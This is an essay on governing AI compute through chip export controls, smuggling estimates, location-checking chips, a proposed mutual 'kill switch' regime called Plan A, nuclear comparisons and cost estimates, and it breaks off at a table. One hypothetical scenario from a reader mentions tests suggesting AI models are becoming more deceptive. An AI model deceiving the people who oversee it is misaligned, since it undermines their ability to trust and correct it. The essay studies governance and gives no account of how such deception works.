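In a 2011 talk and the essay based on it, Doctorow (2012) objects to what a lock does to the computer's owner. He argues that a general-purpose computer needs extra software to refuse a program, and that owners who can see this software will remove it, so its makers hide it or prevent owners from changing it. Some owners find a way round it and tell others, so governments make that illegal too, as a 1996 copyright treaty required.

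He compared this to the nursery rhyme about a woman who swallows a spider to catch a fly and then a bird to catch the spider, because each failed rule leads to a stricter one. He also predicted that the fight over copyright would be minor compared with what followed, because people with more serious fears, such as weapons or engineered organisms, would eventually ask for the same locks. He accepted that some future programs would frighten him too, but concluded that "all attempts at controlling PCs will converge on rootkits", which are programs that hide from the computer's owner.

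Doctorow's best example is Sony's music CDs of 2005. By his count, 6 million of them secretly installed a program that blocked copying of the music and hid itself from the user. After researchers exposed the program, Sony recalled the discs and settled several lawsuits.

Other cases fit the argument to different degrees. North Korea's devices refuse files and also record what their owners do. Green Dam searched what people read and typed for banned content. The GNU Project lists an Adobe program for library e-books that spied on readers to enforce its lock, and a Japanese television lock that let broadcasters collect viewing data. The television lock was meant for pay channels, but broadcasters extended it to free ones. Viewers could buy black-market cards for it.

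DVD players and Nvidia's limiter don't fit that description. An ordinary DVD player reports nothing to the studios, and Nvidia announced publicly what its driver would slow down. In 2011 Doctorow also passed on a warning that governments might abuse Secure Boot, a feature that makes a computer check its software's signature before starting. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes Secure Boot as common on personal computers, but most owners can still switch it off or install Linux.

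Part of the disagreement is about what "spyware" means. Doctorow applies the word to any software that lets outsiders set rules on a computer over its owner's objection. By that definition, every lock in this history is spyware, whether or not it reports anything. If spying means collecting information about the owner, "always" is too strong, because the DVD lock and the limiter collected none. However, neither held for long against people who wanted to break it. The Xbox One did hold, and Microsoft checks consoles when they go online and can ban altered ones.

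A data-centre lock could avoid the deception in the Sony case. The owner of the computers would know it was there, and outside experts could read its code if the design were public, as FlexHEG's would be. It would still collect information, because inspectors would want evidence of what the chips had done. Doctorow's sequence looks much more likely on home computers, where a government that wanted its lock to last would have to stop people from changing their own machines, and then from telling each other how to do it.

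## Could governments make everyone comply?

Governments could probably make large companies comply with controls on AI chips, because a few firms make the chips and most of the chips end up in big data centres. Smugglers are harder to stop, and so are rival governments that expect to gain by cheating. The best evidence comes from American export controls, which have been in force long enough for researchers to estimate how many chips get past them.

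### Export controls and smuggling

The US Commerce Department first applied export controls to chipmaking equipment and to individual companies such as Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip firm, which it blacklisted in 2019. In October 2022 it extended the controls to all chips above certain specifications, and it tightened them a year later. In April 2025 it required a licence even for the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had developed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that requirement in July, and China then restricted H20 imports.

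Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The plausible range is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first added up the known cases of chips going missing on their way to legitimate customers, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. In the largest case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips to a front company. In another, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these allegations. Epoch AI then allowed for undetected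 cases by assuming that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate similar to those for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, which alone changes the total by a factor of eight.

For its second method, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China selling banned chips by their likely sales. Reporters had found dozens of these dealers, some with thousands of chips to sell. The resulting estimate was about 700,000 chips, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The two results are fairly close, though both involve a lot of guesswork. An earlier study by CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, again with a very wide range.

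Only one government was trying to stop these smugglers. Selling the chips is legal inside China, so dealers could advertise online and talk to journalists. If China joined a treaty and prosecuted them, the trade would be much riskier. But Chinese companies can generally rent chips legally in foreign data centres. A worldwide halt would remove that alternative to smuggling, and anyone still determined to train a large model would pay far more for a smuggled chip.

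### The rules of January 2026

The January 2026 rules on AI chips apply to licences for exports to China and Macau, and they relaxed the controls. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials who had normally refused to license Nvidia's H200 and similar chips would now consider each application on its merits. Scott Alexander lists the rules to argue that chip regulation is already normal, but his description makes them sound as if they applied to all sales of AI chips.

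In return, exporters must have an independent American laboratory test the product's performance and security, and the Chinese buyer must have procedures for screening its own customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) adds that exporters must certify that there is enough supply for American customers and that safeguards cover people who use the chips remotely. The new policy covers only direct exports from the United States. Refusal is still the default for chips that reach China through a third country, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

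The performance limit shows how such rules follow the products on sale. JD Supra (2026) gives it as a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 scores about 15,800 and AMD's MI325X about 20,900. President Trump had said he would let China buy both chips, for a 25 per cent fee to the US government, and the limit is just above the score of the faster one.

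So the United States already has a legal basis for asking who uses a chip and from where, which is much of what Plan A would require. However, inspectors would need China's cooperation to check the answers, and China may not want the chips. On the day the department issued the rule, Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, thought China was "rejecting" the H200.

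### Chips that report where they are

Several bills in Congress would go further. The best known, the Chip Security Act, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location before export. An August 2025 version from the House Rules Committee (2025) gives the Commerce Department a year to impose this requirement, using whatever technology is feasible when the bill becomes law. Exporters would also have to report chips that end up where they shouldn't.

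The Chip Security Act has support from both parties. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. *Tech* (2026), a news item from Senator Banks's office, reported that by July Senate leaders were expected to add it to the annual defence bill. They also planned to add the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, two related bills that aim to keep AI chips and the machines that make them away from China. Congress usually finishes the defence bill in December, so the Chip Security Act could still be changed or dropped. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling. It then went to the House, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*.

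None of this would stop a chip from working. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, cites a clause stating that nothing in the bill requires a "kill switch" or any other mechanism that hinders a chip's operation. Members of Congress have therefore agreed to location checks but, at least in this bill, ruled out the remote shutdown that Plan A needs.

Nvidia campaigned against both location checks and built-in shutdown switches. In August 2025 it published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.", arguing that a shutdown switch built into hardware is a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit. The company has an obvious commercial interest, because foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can switch off. Its technical point is still fair, since thieves would have a very strong reason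 to steal a key that could stop millions of chips. Later that year Nvidia developed optional software that helps data-centre owners see where their chips are, so it evidently objects less to location checks when customers can choose them.

Nvidia published its statement a few days after China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the company to explain suspected back doors in the H20. The regulator cited American calls for tracking and claimed that American experts had said the technology to locate Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia denied that any back door existed, and nobody has publicly shown one.

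The episode shows how unilateral controls can undermine a later agreement. Every American proposal to track or disable exported chips gives China another reason to buy Chinese ones, whose production and sale the United States can't monitor. A shared lock with a public design, such as FlexHEG, might reassure both governments, but it would have to be ready before they stopped using each other's hardware.

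### The right to compute

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 Montana became the first to pass a "right to compute" law, which lets the state restrict people's lawful use or ownership of "computational resources" only where this is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts use much the same test for laws that limit free speech. Legislators in New Hampshire have since proposed adding such a right to the state constitution, and the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group that drafts bills for state politicians, has adopted a model version.

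Montana's definition covers almost every kind of hardware, software and algorithm, so the law applies equally to laptops and data centres. A lock on every home computer would probably fail the law's test, because the state would have to show that nothing milder would work. A register of very large data centres would be more likely to pass. Preventing a catastrophe is a compelling interest, but judges would want evidence that the catastrophe is likely, which is what experts disagree about most. The law does require anyone who puts an AI system in control of critical infrastructure to have a policy for managing the risks.

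Such laws can't block a national scheme, because US federal statutes and treaties override state law. They could stop a state from acting before Congress does. They also give opponents of chip controls a principle to organise around. If enough states adopt them, senators from those states would be less likely to approve a treaty.

### Finding the chips that already exist

A treaty would have to cover the chips already in use as well as new ones. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5 per cent of them. Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten that most of the chips are in data centres that are hard to hide, because they are as large as small cities and use the output of entire power stations. Inspectors would find the others by following the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Both governments would then move nearly all the chips to licensed sites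 and let the other side's auditors in.

The remaining 1.5 per cent is a lot of hardware. If Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are 3 per cent of the world's stock, the total is about 22 million. A correction Epoch AI (2026) published in April put a million H100-equivalents at about 5 per cent of the total, which implies 20 million. On these figures, 1.5 per cent is 300,000 to 330,000 H100-equivalents.

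No single country would have all of those, though. China has about 2 million chips if smuggled ones make up a third of its total, so hiding 1.5 per cent would leave it with a secret stock of 30,000. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, these would take just under a day to perform 10^24 operations, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow anyone to use for training a model. They would reach 10^26 in a little over three months. The United States could hide several times as many chips, because its companies own most of the world's AI chips.

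Smuggling also casts doubt on the 98.5 per cent figure. Sales records lead inspectors to the first buyer, which may be a front company with an empty warehouse. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips amount to twice the share that Plan A expects to miss. The Chinese government could probably find most of them if it wanted to, since they need buildings and electricity. But a government planning to cheat would hide the chips that its rival had no record of. Thirty thousand H100s draw nearly 40 megawatts before cooling, which might stand out at one site but would be much less noticeable spread across a dozen.

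Outside estimates of China's chip stock are poor. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* finds so much uncertainty that it calls for the United States to monitor cloud companies and require them to identify their customers. American auditors who don't know how many chips China has can't calculate what percentage they have found. *Verification for International AI Governance*, however, concludes that governments could verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative advances, and some of them with existing hardware. It reaches this conclusion under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics.

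Plan A doesn't depend on finding every chip. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project calculates that a hidden project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. In its scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents when the world has 200 million, half of them doing AI research. The hidden project would have a two-hundredth of the hardware available for open research, and its chips would wear out. However, Plan A also requires companies to publish their discoveries, which people working in secret could read. If someone published a method that needed only a small amount of hardware, the ten-year estimate would no longer hold.

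### Mutual shutdown

Even if each government could see the other's chips, it would need some way to respond to cheating. Plan A proposes mutually assured compute destruction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. Either government could halt the other's AI computing, at first with crude kill switches and later with cryptographic locks.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a July 2026 interview published with *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that the aim is to cancel the hardware overhang. He thinks the world could have ten or even a hundred times as much AI computing power by the time a deal collapsed. Both sides would lose the data centres built since the deal began, which would put them roughly back where they started. Each would hold kill switches for the other's new machines or be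 able to destroy them, and an attack on new machines in third countries need not start a war.

Letting each country shut down the other's new chips takes away much of the reward for cheating. If China began training a forbidden model in a declared data centre, the United States could shut down China's new chips, and China would do the same to the United States. Neither could then use its growing stock of hardware to win a race. The threat does little to deter a secret project, because a country can't shut down chips it hasn't found.

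### Is it a deal?

The post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, published soon after Plan A in July 2026, mainly objects that the two powers would have no agreed way to settle a dispute before one of them used the switch. Its example comes from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company comes close to building an AI that learns on the job in 2031. Chinese regulators think it is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The American president phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually accepts the ban in return for an equal one in America.

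International agreements usually try to prevent this kind of confrontation. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. The critic doubts that the omission of such a procedure is an accident, because with only two members nobody could break a tie, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

Governments would also have to decide when to use the switch. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, and both sides know it can. The critic compares an AI emergency to a world in which a panel of quarrelling experts has to decide whether the missiles are in the air. A government that doubted its rival would act on such evidence might worry more that the rival would use the switch for other reasons. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, for instance,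 its leaders might calculate that destroying everyone's chips would put them ahead. They might also fear that an unstable American president would use the switch on impulse, since it would kill nobody.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined how a real warning sign might appear. An Indian company publishes a vague paper about new training data that seems only to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics notice that the model has also become cleverer. The American regulator has 200 staff and many complaints to handle, including some about bias and about an ocean data centre harming fish. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies elsewhere have copied the technique. Tests a month later suggest that the models may be getting more deceptive, but nobody can identify a moment when anyone broke the rules.

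Some warning signs would be much clearer. If a government expelled the inspectors or covered their cameras, everyone would know within hours. A treaty could make either act trigger a shutdown, and negotiators would find these acts easier to define than "dangerous research". This would not solve the Indian case, where everything happens in full view of the inspectors.

*What Plan A Cannot Verify*, a sympathetic essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds the same weakness in Plan A's own list of ways it could fail. In those scenarios, the monitoring generally works, but regulators defer to the companies they oversee, or leaders persuade themselves that a risky project is safe. The essay recommends a code of personal conduct for the officials involved. That seems a weak remedy for pressure on this scale, but the essay is right about the problem, because people would have to interpret the evidence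 and some of them would want to dismiss it.

The AI Futures Project replied under the critical post that its members had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design. It argued that even a loose arrangement, with published research and mutual shutdown, would be a large improvement on the present race. That may well be true once a deal is in force, but the critic answered that the missing procedure would keep governments from signing one, because they would be giving a rival a definite power in order to avoid a vague danger from AI.

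### Who would want to sign?

Plan A assumes that China would agree because it would otherwise lose the race. The critic is much less sure. He puts America's lead in AI models at about eight months and points out that China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. A confident, rising power might not believe that a gap of a few months threatened it, even if it did. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for artificial general intelligence. Officials with other aims for AI may feel little urgency about a treaty to delay superintelligence.

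The AI Futures Project accepted that its argument would be weaker if China caught up, but replied that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. This is reasonable, though it means the leading country is always reluctant to make one. Anthropic, a leading American developer, has urged the United States to protect its advantage in chips and not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A government that took this advice would sign a deal only after losing its lead, when China might see no need for one.

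Fear of AI itself could still lead both countries to negotiate, since a superintelligence that nobody controls would endanger the leader as much as the follower. Readers of the AI Futures Project's announcement disagreed about whether fear would be enough to keep them in a treaty. One argued that each country could always gain by secretly building something slightly more powerful than the treaty allowed, however low the limit. Another thought that governments frightened enough to sign would be too frightened to cheat, and that spies would probably expose a large secret project.

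Forcing countries to comply would work less well than winning their consent. American allies control the best chipmaking equipment, but China refines most of the world's rare earths and has restricted their export during trade disputes. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises policymakers for focusing narrowly on chips, cloud services and models while China strengthens its position in the layers beneath them.

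Promises made by an American president might not be reliable either. Friedman objects that Plan A treats the United States as if the president could just give orders. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress passes the laws and provides the money, and the courts would hear claims from owners whose property the government had locked or moved to Mongolia. A formal treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. An agreement without the Senate would be quicker, but the next president could abandon it, as Trump abandoned the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expected a government that really believed in superintelligence to take over the companies.

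### Chips compared with uranium

Supporters of chip controls often point to the treaties that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In some respects chips should be easier to control than bomb materials. Despite sanctions and sabotage, Iran had installed about 19,000 uranium-enrichment centrifuges by 2015, some of them inside a mountain. Pakistan had earlier built its own from stolen European designs, and a Pakistani network sold the technology to Libya and North Korea. Nobody has built the most advanced chip factories this way. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* describes the EUV machines these factories use as bus-sized, 200-ton devices that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each, and estimates that even an advanced country would need over ten years to copy the supply chain.

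Hidden AI chips would also become less of a problem for inspectors over time, because they are obsolete or broken after several years, whereas enriched uranium remains usable indefinitely. A country that hid some chips in 2027 would have to replace them in the 2030s.

Once inspectors have found uranium, they can judge its intended use much more easily than that of an AI chip. Most power stations use fuel containing 3 to 5 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90 per cent. Inspectors can measure the difference, and can even detect forbidden enrichment in dust wiped from a wall. An AI chip that has trained a dangerous model looks exactly like one that has been answering customers' questions. A limit on uranium is also more stable. International inspectors count 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and that amount will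 not fall threefold next year, whereas a limit on computing would have to keep falling as algorithms improved.

Chips also have many more lawful uses than uranium. The world has about 440 nuclear power reactors, while AI chips serve banks, hospitals, laboratories and hundreds of millions of chatbot users. Schneider-Joseph had these users in mind when he rejected the comparison with uranium.

Opinions differ on whether the nuclear record counts as a success. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, four more than when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. A similar record would be a good result for people who want to slow AI down, as Plan A proposes, but not for those who believe that the first superintelligence will kill everyone, because they can't accept even one failure.

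Kokotajlo points to another difference from nuclear weapons, which seldom endanger the country that owns them and which a president can't easily use to become a dictator at home. He thinks advanced AI could do both kinds of harm, which would give each government a selfish reason for restraint that nuclear powers lacked. He prefers the Second World War as a model of cooperation, when American and Soviet officials who deeply distrusted each other worked together every day against a common enemy. But that enemy had already attacked both countries, and most politicians do not yet see AI as a common enemy.

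### Politics in September 2026

President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that he would "encourage" superintelligence and "not rein it in", Common Dreams reported. He also told his administration to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents, because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The Sanders–Casar bill to ban superintelligence appeared the day after the speech, but Trump's party controls Congress.

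Some AI developers were more cautious. Ten days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and eventually cooperation between countries. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Neither statement committed anyone to locks on chips, and a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again when a rival overtakes it.

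Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules. He argues that Chinese developers learn a good deal from American research, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. A president could begin this without a treaty, but would have to want to slow AI down. Alexander doesn't expect serious political interest in Plan A until 2028 or 2029, when its supporters think the danger will be harder to ignore.

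On 25 September, after Trump met Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios, with another exchange due by November. The Chinese government calls the dialogue the China–US AI Dialogue. The channel could eventually provide some of the procedure that Plan A lacks, since officials would already know whom to call and what evidence to bring. But as announced, it gives neither country the right to inspect the other's data centres, count its chips or switch them off.

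## What would it cost in the first years?

The first years would cost from perhaps tens of billions of dollars, for rules on AI chips, to trillions, for a lock on every phone and laptop. Nobody has published a full estimate for any of the proposals, so most of the totals come from arithmetic on company accounts and shop prices.

### Rules for data centres

The best-known figure for the cost of data-centre controls is a guess. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposes that Plan A's rules would raise the price of AI chips by "a few percent", but he did no calculation and admits that he doesn't know. He also expects the AI chip industry to move from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying they are to work in. These percentiles are just as rough. His own estimate was a move from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert he consulted suggested 20th to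 95th, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable gave 60th to 97th.

Percentiles can't be converted into dollars, but Alexander offers a comparison with Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug whose makers and sellers already have to register and accept inspections. A month's supply costs only $14, but the rules also bring extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional "crippling shortages". Delays could matter in the chip industry too. If computing prices fall 30 per cent a year, the rate Alexander cites, a chip that waits a month in a warehouse for a permit loses roughly 3 per cent of its value.

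Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware count after their first-quarter results. A 1 per cent increase would cost the four firms $7.25 billion a year, and a 3 per cent increase about $22 billion. These figures overstate the effect of higher chip prices, because the firms also spend on land, buildings and power. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). At that rate, a 1 per cent rise in Nvidia's prices would cost those customers $2.4 billion a year, and a 3 per cent rise about $7 billion.

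Alexander argues that the general fall in prices would soon offset the increase. On his figures, a 3 per cent rise would disappear in about a month. But The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that American prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades. That figure covers much more than AI chips, so it doesn't refute Alexander's trend, but it makes the trend a poor guide to what buyers will pay next year.

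Inspectors would cost little by comparison. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget to check around 1,300 nuclear sites. If AI inspections cost ten times as much, because inspectors stayed on site all year, the bill would be under $2 billion a year, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of the four firms' spending. The locks could cost more than the inspectors. The encryption that Petrie and Aarne describe would use about 3 per cent of a chip's computing power, which is roughly equivalent to raising the chip's price by 3 per cent. Alexander's guess also leaves out Plan A's most expensive requirement, that the two powers put many new data centres in third countries.

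The big cloud companies would pay first and pass on what they could. Small firms would find the costs harder to bear. Fortune (2026) reported in May that high chip prices were already keeping start-ups and mid-sized companies out of some markets and putting poorer countries at a greater disadvantage. Fixed costs would add to the burden on small firms, since a firm with 3,000 chips needs a compliance department almost as much as a firm with a million.

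### Stopping production

A halt to AI chip production would hit Nvidia first. The company had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. At that rate, data centres would bring in about $430 billion a year. Nvidia expects total revenue to keep rising, to $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026).

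Lost revenue is larger than the economic loss, because Nvidia would also stop paying for most of what goes into its chips. Its net income was $65.3 billion in the quarter, or about $260 billion at an annual rate. The economic loss would also include the losses of suppliers and workers who couldn't find equally good work elsewhere, many of them in Taiwan and South Korea.

Nvidia has also committed to spending $390 billion on supplies and capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. The total was $279 billion three months earlier and grew mainly because of long contracts for memory. Of the $390 billion, $69 billion falls due by late January 2027 and another $203 billion in the following financial year. If a treaty stopped production, Nvidia and the memory makers would have to settle who paid for memory that no longer had a use in AI.

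Some of that memory capacity could go into other products, which might benefit consumers. Fortune attributes higher prices for electronics and cars to expensive chips, and a halt would remove the customers who have been outbidding everyone else. However, factories would need time to switch, and a plan that also closed the most advanced factories would lose this benefit.

### Shares and debt

Share prices would fall within hours of a halt being announced. The top 20 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, made up 52 per cent of its value in late 2025, and AI-related companies dominated the top ten, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025). The whole index was then worth nearly $60 trillion. If those 20 companies lost a third of their value and the rest held theirs, the index would fall 17 per cent, a paper loss of about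 $10 trillion. The one-third is an assumption, and the top 20 include some banks and retailers that might lose much less.

Adding this $10 trillion to Nvidia's lost profits would count the same money twice, because a share price is mostly a forecast of future profits. The losses would still reach ordinary people. About 62 per cent of Americans reported owning shares in 2025, and about 54 per cent of those earning $30,000 to $80,000 had investment accounts.

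Debt could spread the damage further. Technology companies have begun to borrow heavily for data centres, sometimes through separate firms that own the building and rent it back to them. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a Vanderbilt University report, warns that such "opaque financial engineering" could make an AI crash more like the 2008 financial crisis than the dot-com bust. Fortune (2025) describes a similar worry about companies such as Digital Realty and Equinix, which lease data centres to the technology giants. If they lost tenants just as their loans came due, lenders in the private credit market could be in trouble too.

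The effect on lenders depends on which activity governments stop. Some lenders hold AI chips as security. Another Fortune (2025) article reports that critics of the cloud company CoreWeave fear its lenders would dump large numbers of used chips if it couldn't renew its loans, driving down the price. A ban on large training runs could also lower the price by reducing demand for chips. A halt to chip production alone would probably make existing chips more valuable and CoreWeave's lenders safer. The borrowers worst off would then be those with a half-finished building and no chips to put in it.

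### How much growth depends on AI spending

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth differ mainly in how they treat imports. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces itself. If a shop buys a Chinese sofa for $500 and sells it for $1,000, American GDP mostly records the $500 difference, as an economist explains in ColoradoBiz. The same accounting applies to servers full of Taiwanese chips.

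Rubinton and Patro (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis measured the effect of AI-related investment in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth*. They found that it contributed 0.97 percentage points to GDP growth in the first three quarters of 2025, before subtracting imports, according to a secondary source, PeerLabs' *Signal Briefing / SB-2026-009* (2026). Similar spending contributed 0.81 points in 2000, at the end of the dot-com boom.

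Subtracting imports lowers the figure a good deal. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, attribute about 0.73 points of the 2.1 per cent growth in the first quarter of 2026 to AI, after subtracting 0.45 points for imports, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that by the third quarter imports roughly cancelled out AI's boost to growth. Investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent that quarter, according to the first official estimate, reported in Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

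A halt would still have a cost, because these figures measure how fast AI spending is rising, and a halt would make it fall. The four firms' $725 billion is 2.3 per cent of American GDP, which is about $31 trillion. If all of that spending stopped, and half of it had gone on imports, GDP would drop by about 1.2 per cent. This is probably too high for a ban on chip production alone, because some of the money goes on other things and some is spent abroad. Builders and power companies would lose the most, since Econbrowser identifies data centres and power stations as the spending most likely to support other American business.

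A fall in consumer spending might do more damage than a fall in construction. The National Memo calculates that total wages rose only 0.6 per cent after inflation over the past year, while consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the third quarter, and suggests that richer households are spending their stock-market gains. Economists often assume that people cut spending by 2 to 5 cents for each dollar they lose on shares. If Americans owned all the shares, a $10 trillion loss would therefore cut spending by $200–500 billion, or 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of GDP.

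Together the two effects come to roughly 2 or 3 per cent of GDP, compared with a fall of about 4 per cent in the recession of 2007–09. That lends some support to David Sacks, the White House adviser, who said in 2025 that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession (recounted by the Institute for New Economic Thinking). But lower interest rates could reduce the loss, and other projects would use some of the workers and materials. Businesses in parts of the country can't get construction workers now, and construction other than data centres has been shrinking since the start of 2025.

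### Paying the owners

Readers discussing Plan A online argued about how its effect on share prices would compare with that of dismantling the chip supply chain, a variant of Plan S. One participant who favoured dismantling accepted that it would cause a "huge stock market crash" and that compensating the companies would be expensive. He first guessed that the loss would be at most twice as large as under Plan A, which would also disappoint investors who expect rapid growth.

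Others objected that delaying enormous growth by a century must be worse than delaying it by ten years, and that Plan A would allow a lot of growth in the meantime. He then revised his estimate of Plan A's initial crash to 30 to 50 per cent of the one that dismantling would cause. He reasoned that Plan A begins with a temporary shutdown, and investors couldn't be sure it would end. He also expected them to dislike the plan to put data centres in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese bombs. A sceptic replied that investors would also see a good chance of the pause ending soon, which would be very unlikely once the machines had been scrapped. None of these estimates came from a financial model, but it is plausible that prices would fall further if the announcement were harder to reverse.

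Compensation would depend on what governments bought. The world has perhaps 20 to 22 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's figures. Plan A's reporting threshold implies a price of about $6,400 for each, because newer chips provide more computing power per dollar, while an actual H100 has sold for $30,000 to $40,000. Buying every AI chip would therefore cost between $130 billion and $880 billion. Buying Nvidia, TSMC and ASML would cost far more, since they were together worth more than $6 trillion at the end of 2025, nearly as much as the US federal government spends in a year. Governments could pay less by banning the companies' products without buying the companies, but they would then face lawsuits and opposition from shareholders.

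### Locking every device

Everyone who owns a computer would pay for universal controls. Suppose the world has 5 billion phones, laptops and home computers, and a new one costs $400 on average. Replacing them all would cost $2 trillion. Most people would have bought a new device within a few years anyway, so if the average device is halfway through its life, the loss from replacing them early is about $1 trillion. But factories ship roughly 1.5 billion phones and computers a year, and at that rate they would need more than three years to replace them all.

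Software updates would be much cheaper for devices that already check signatures, such as iPhones. If testing and support cost $10 a device, which is a guess, 5 billion updates would cost $50 billion. Older machines no longer get updates. Many hospital scanners run for ten years or more on an old operating system, so hospitals would need either exemptions or new scanners.

Failures of the licensing system would be expensive, even without counting the wrongful refusals that any such system would produce. The closest precedent is the outage of 19 July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. Parametrix, an insurance firm that monitors cloud services, estimated that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and put its own loss at $500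 million. Researchers in San Diego later found signs of disruption at more than 700 American hospitals.

If the locks on 5 billion devices failed for a day, a sensible ceiling on the loss would be about $320 billion, the value of the goods and services the world produces in a day, though this leaves out deaths and lasting damage. Five billion is nearly 600 times the number of devices in the CrowdStrike failure, and multiplying that loss by 600 gives about $3.2 trillion. That must be too high, because CrowdStrike's customers were airlines, banks and hospitals, while most of the 5 billion devices are ordinary phones. Locked devices could keep working for a month after their licences expired, so that a short failure did no harm, but this would also give anyone who wanted to train a forbidden model a month to do it.

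Programmers would bear a cost every day, whether or not the system failed. GitHub, the main website for sharing code, has more than 180 million registered developers. If each had to pay $99 a year, the price of membership in Apple's developer programme, the total would be about $18 billion a year. Many of them write open-source software for free and would probably stop if they had to pay. The economists Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated in 2024 that companies would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software didn't exist. Locks wouldn't destroy all of it, but losing even a small part would be serious.

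The lock would be a particular problem for scientists, many of whom work in Python, a language whose programs run inside another program called an interpreter. If the lock let the interpreter run any script, anyone could write AI training code in Python, as most AI developers already do. If every script needed approval, a biologist who changed one line of an analysis would need a new approval before running it. Games would probably be less of a problem, because console makers have approved every title for decades, but players who modify games at home would still be affected.

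### Who pays, and for how long

Governments could undo some costs much more easily than others. Repealing the rules would end the paperwork, but it wouldn't bring back a factory that had lost its machines and staff. According to MIRI's draft treaty, building a chip industry from nothing might take a decade or more.

| Control | Cost | Size | Basis | Who pays first | Does it end with the controls? |
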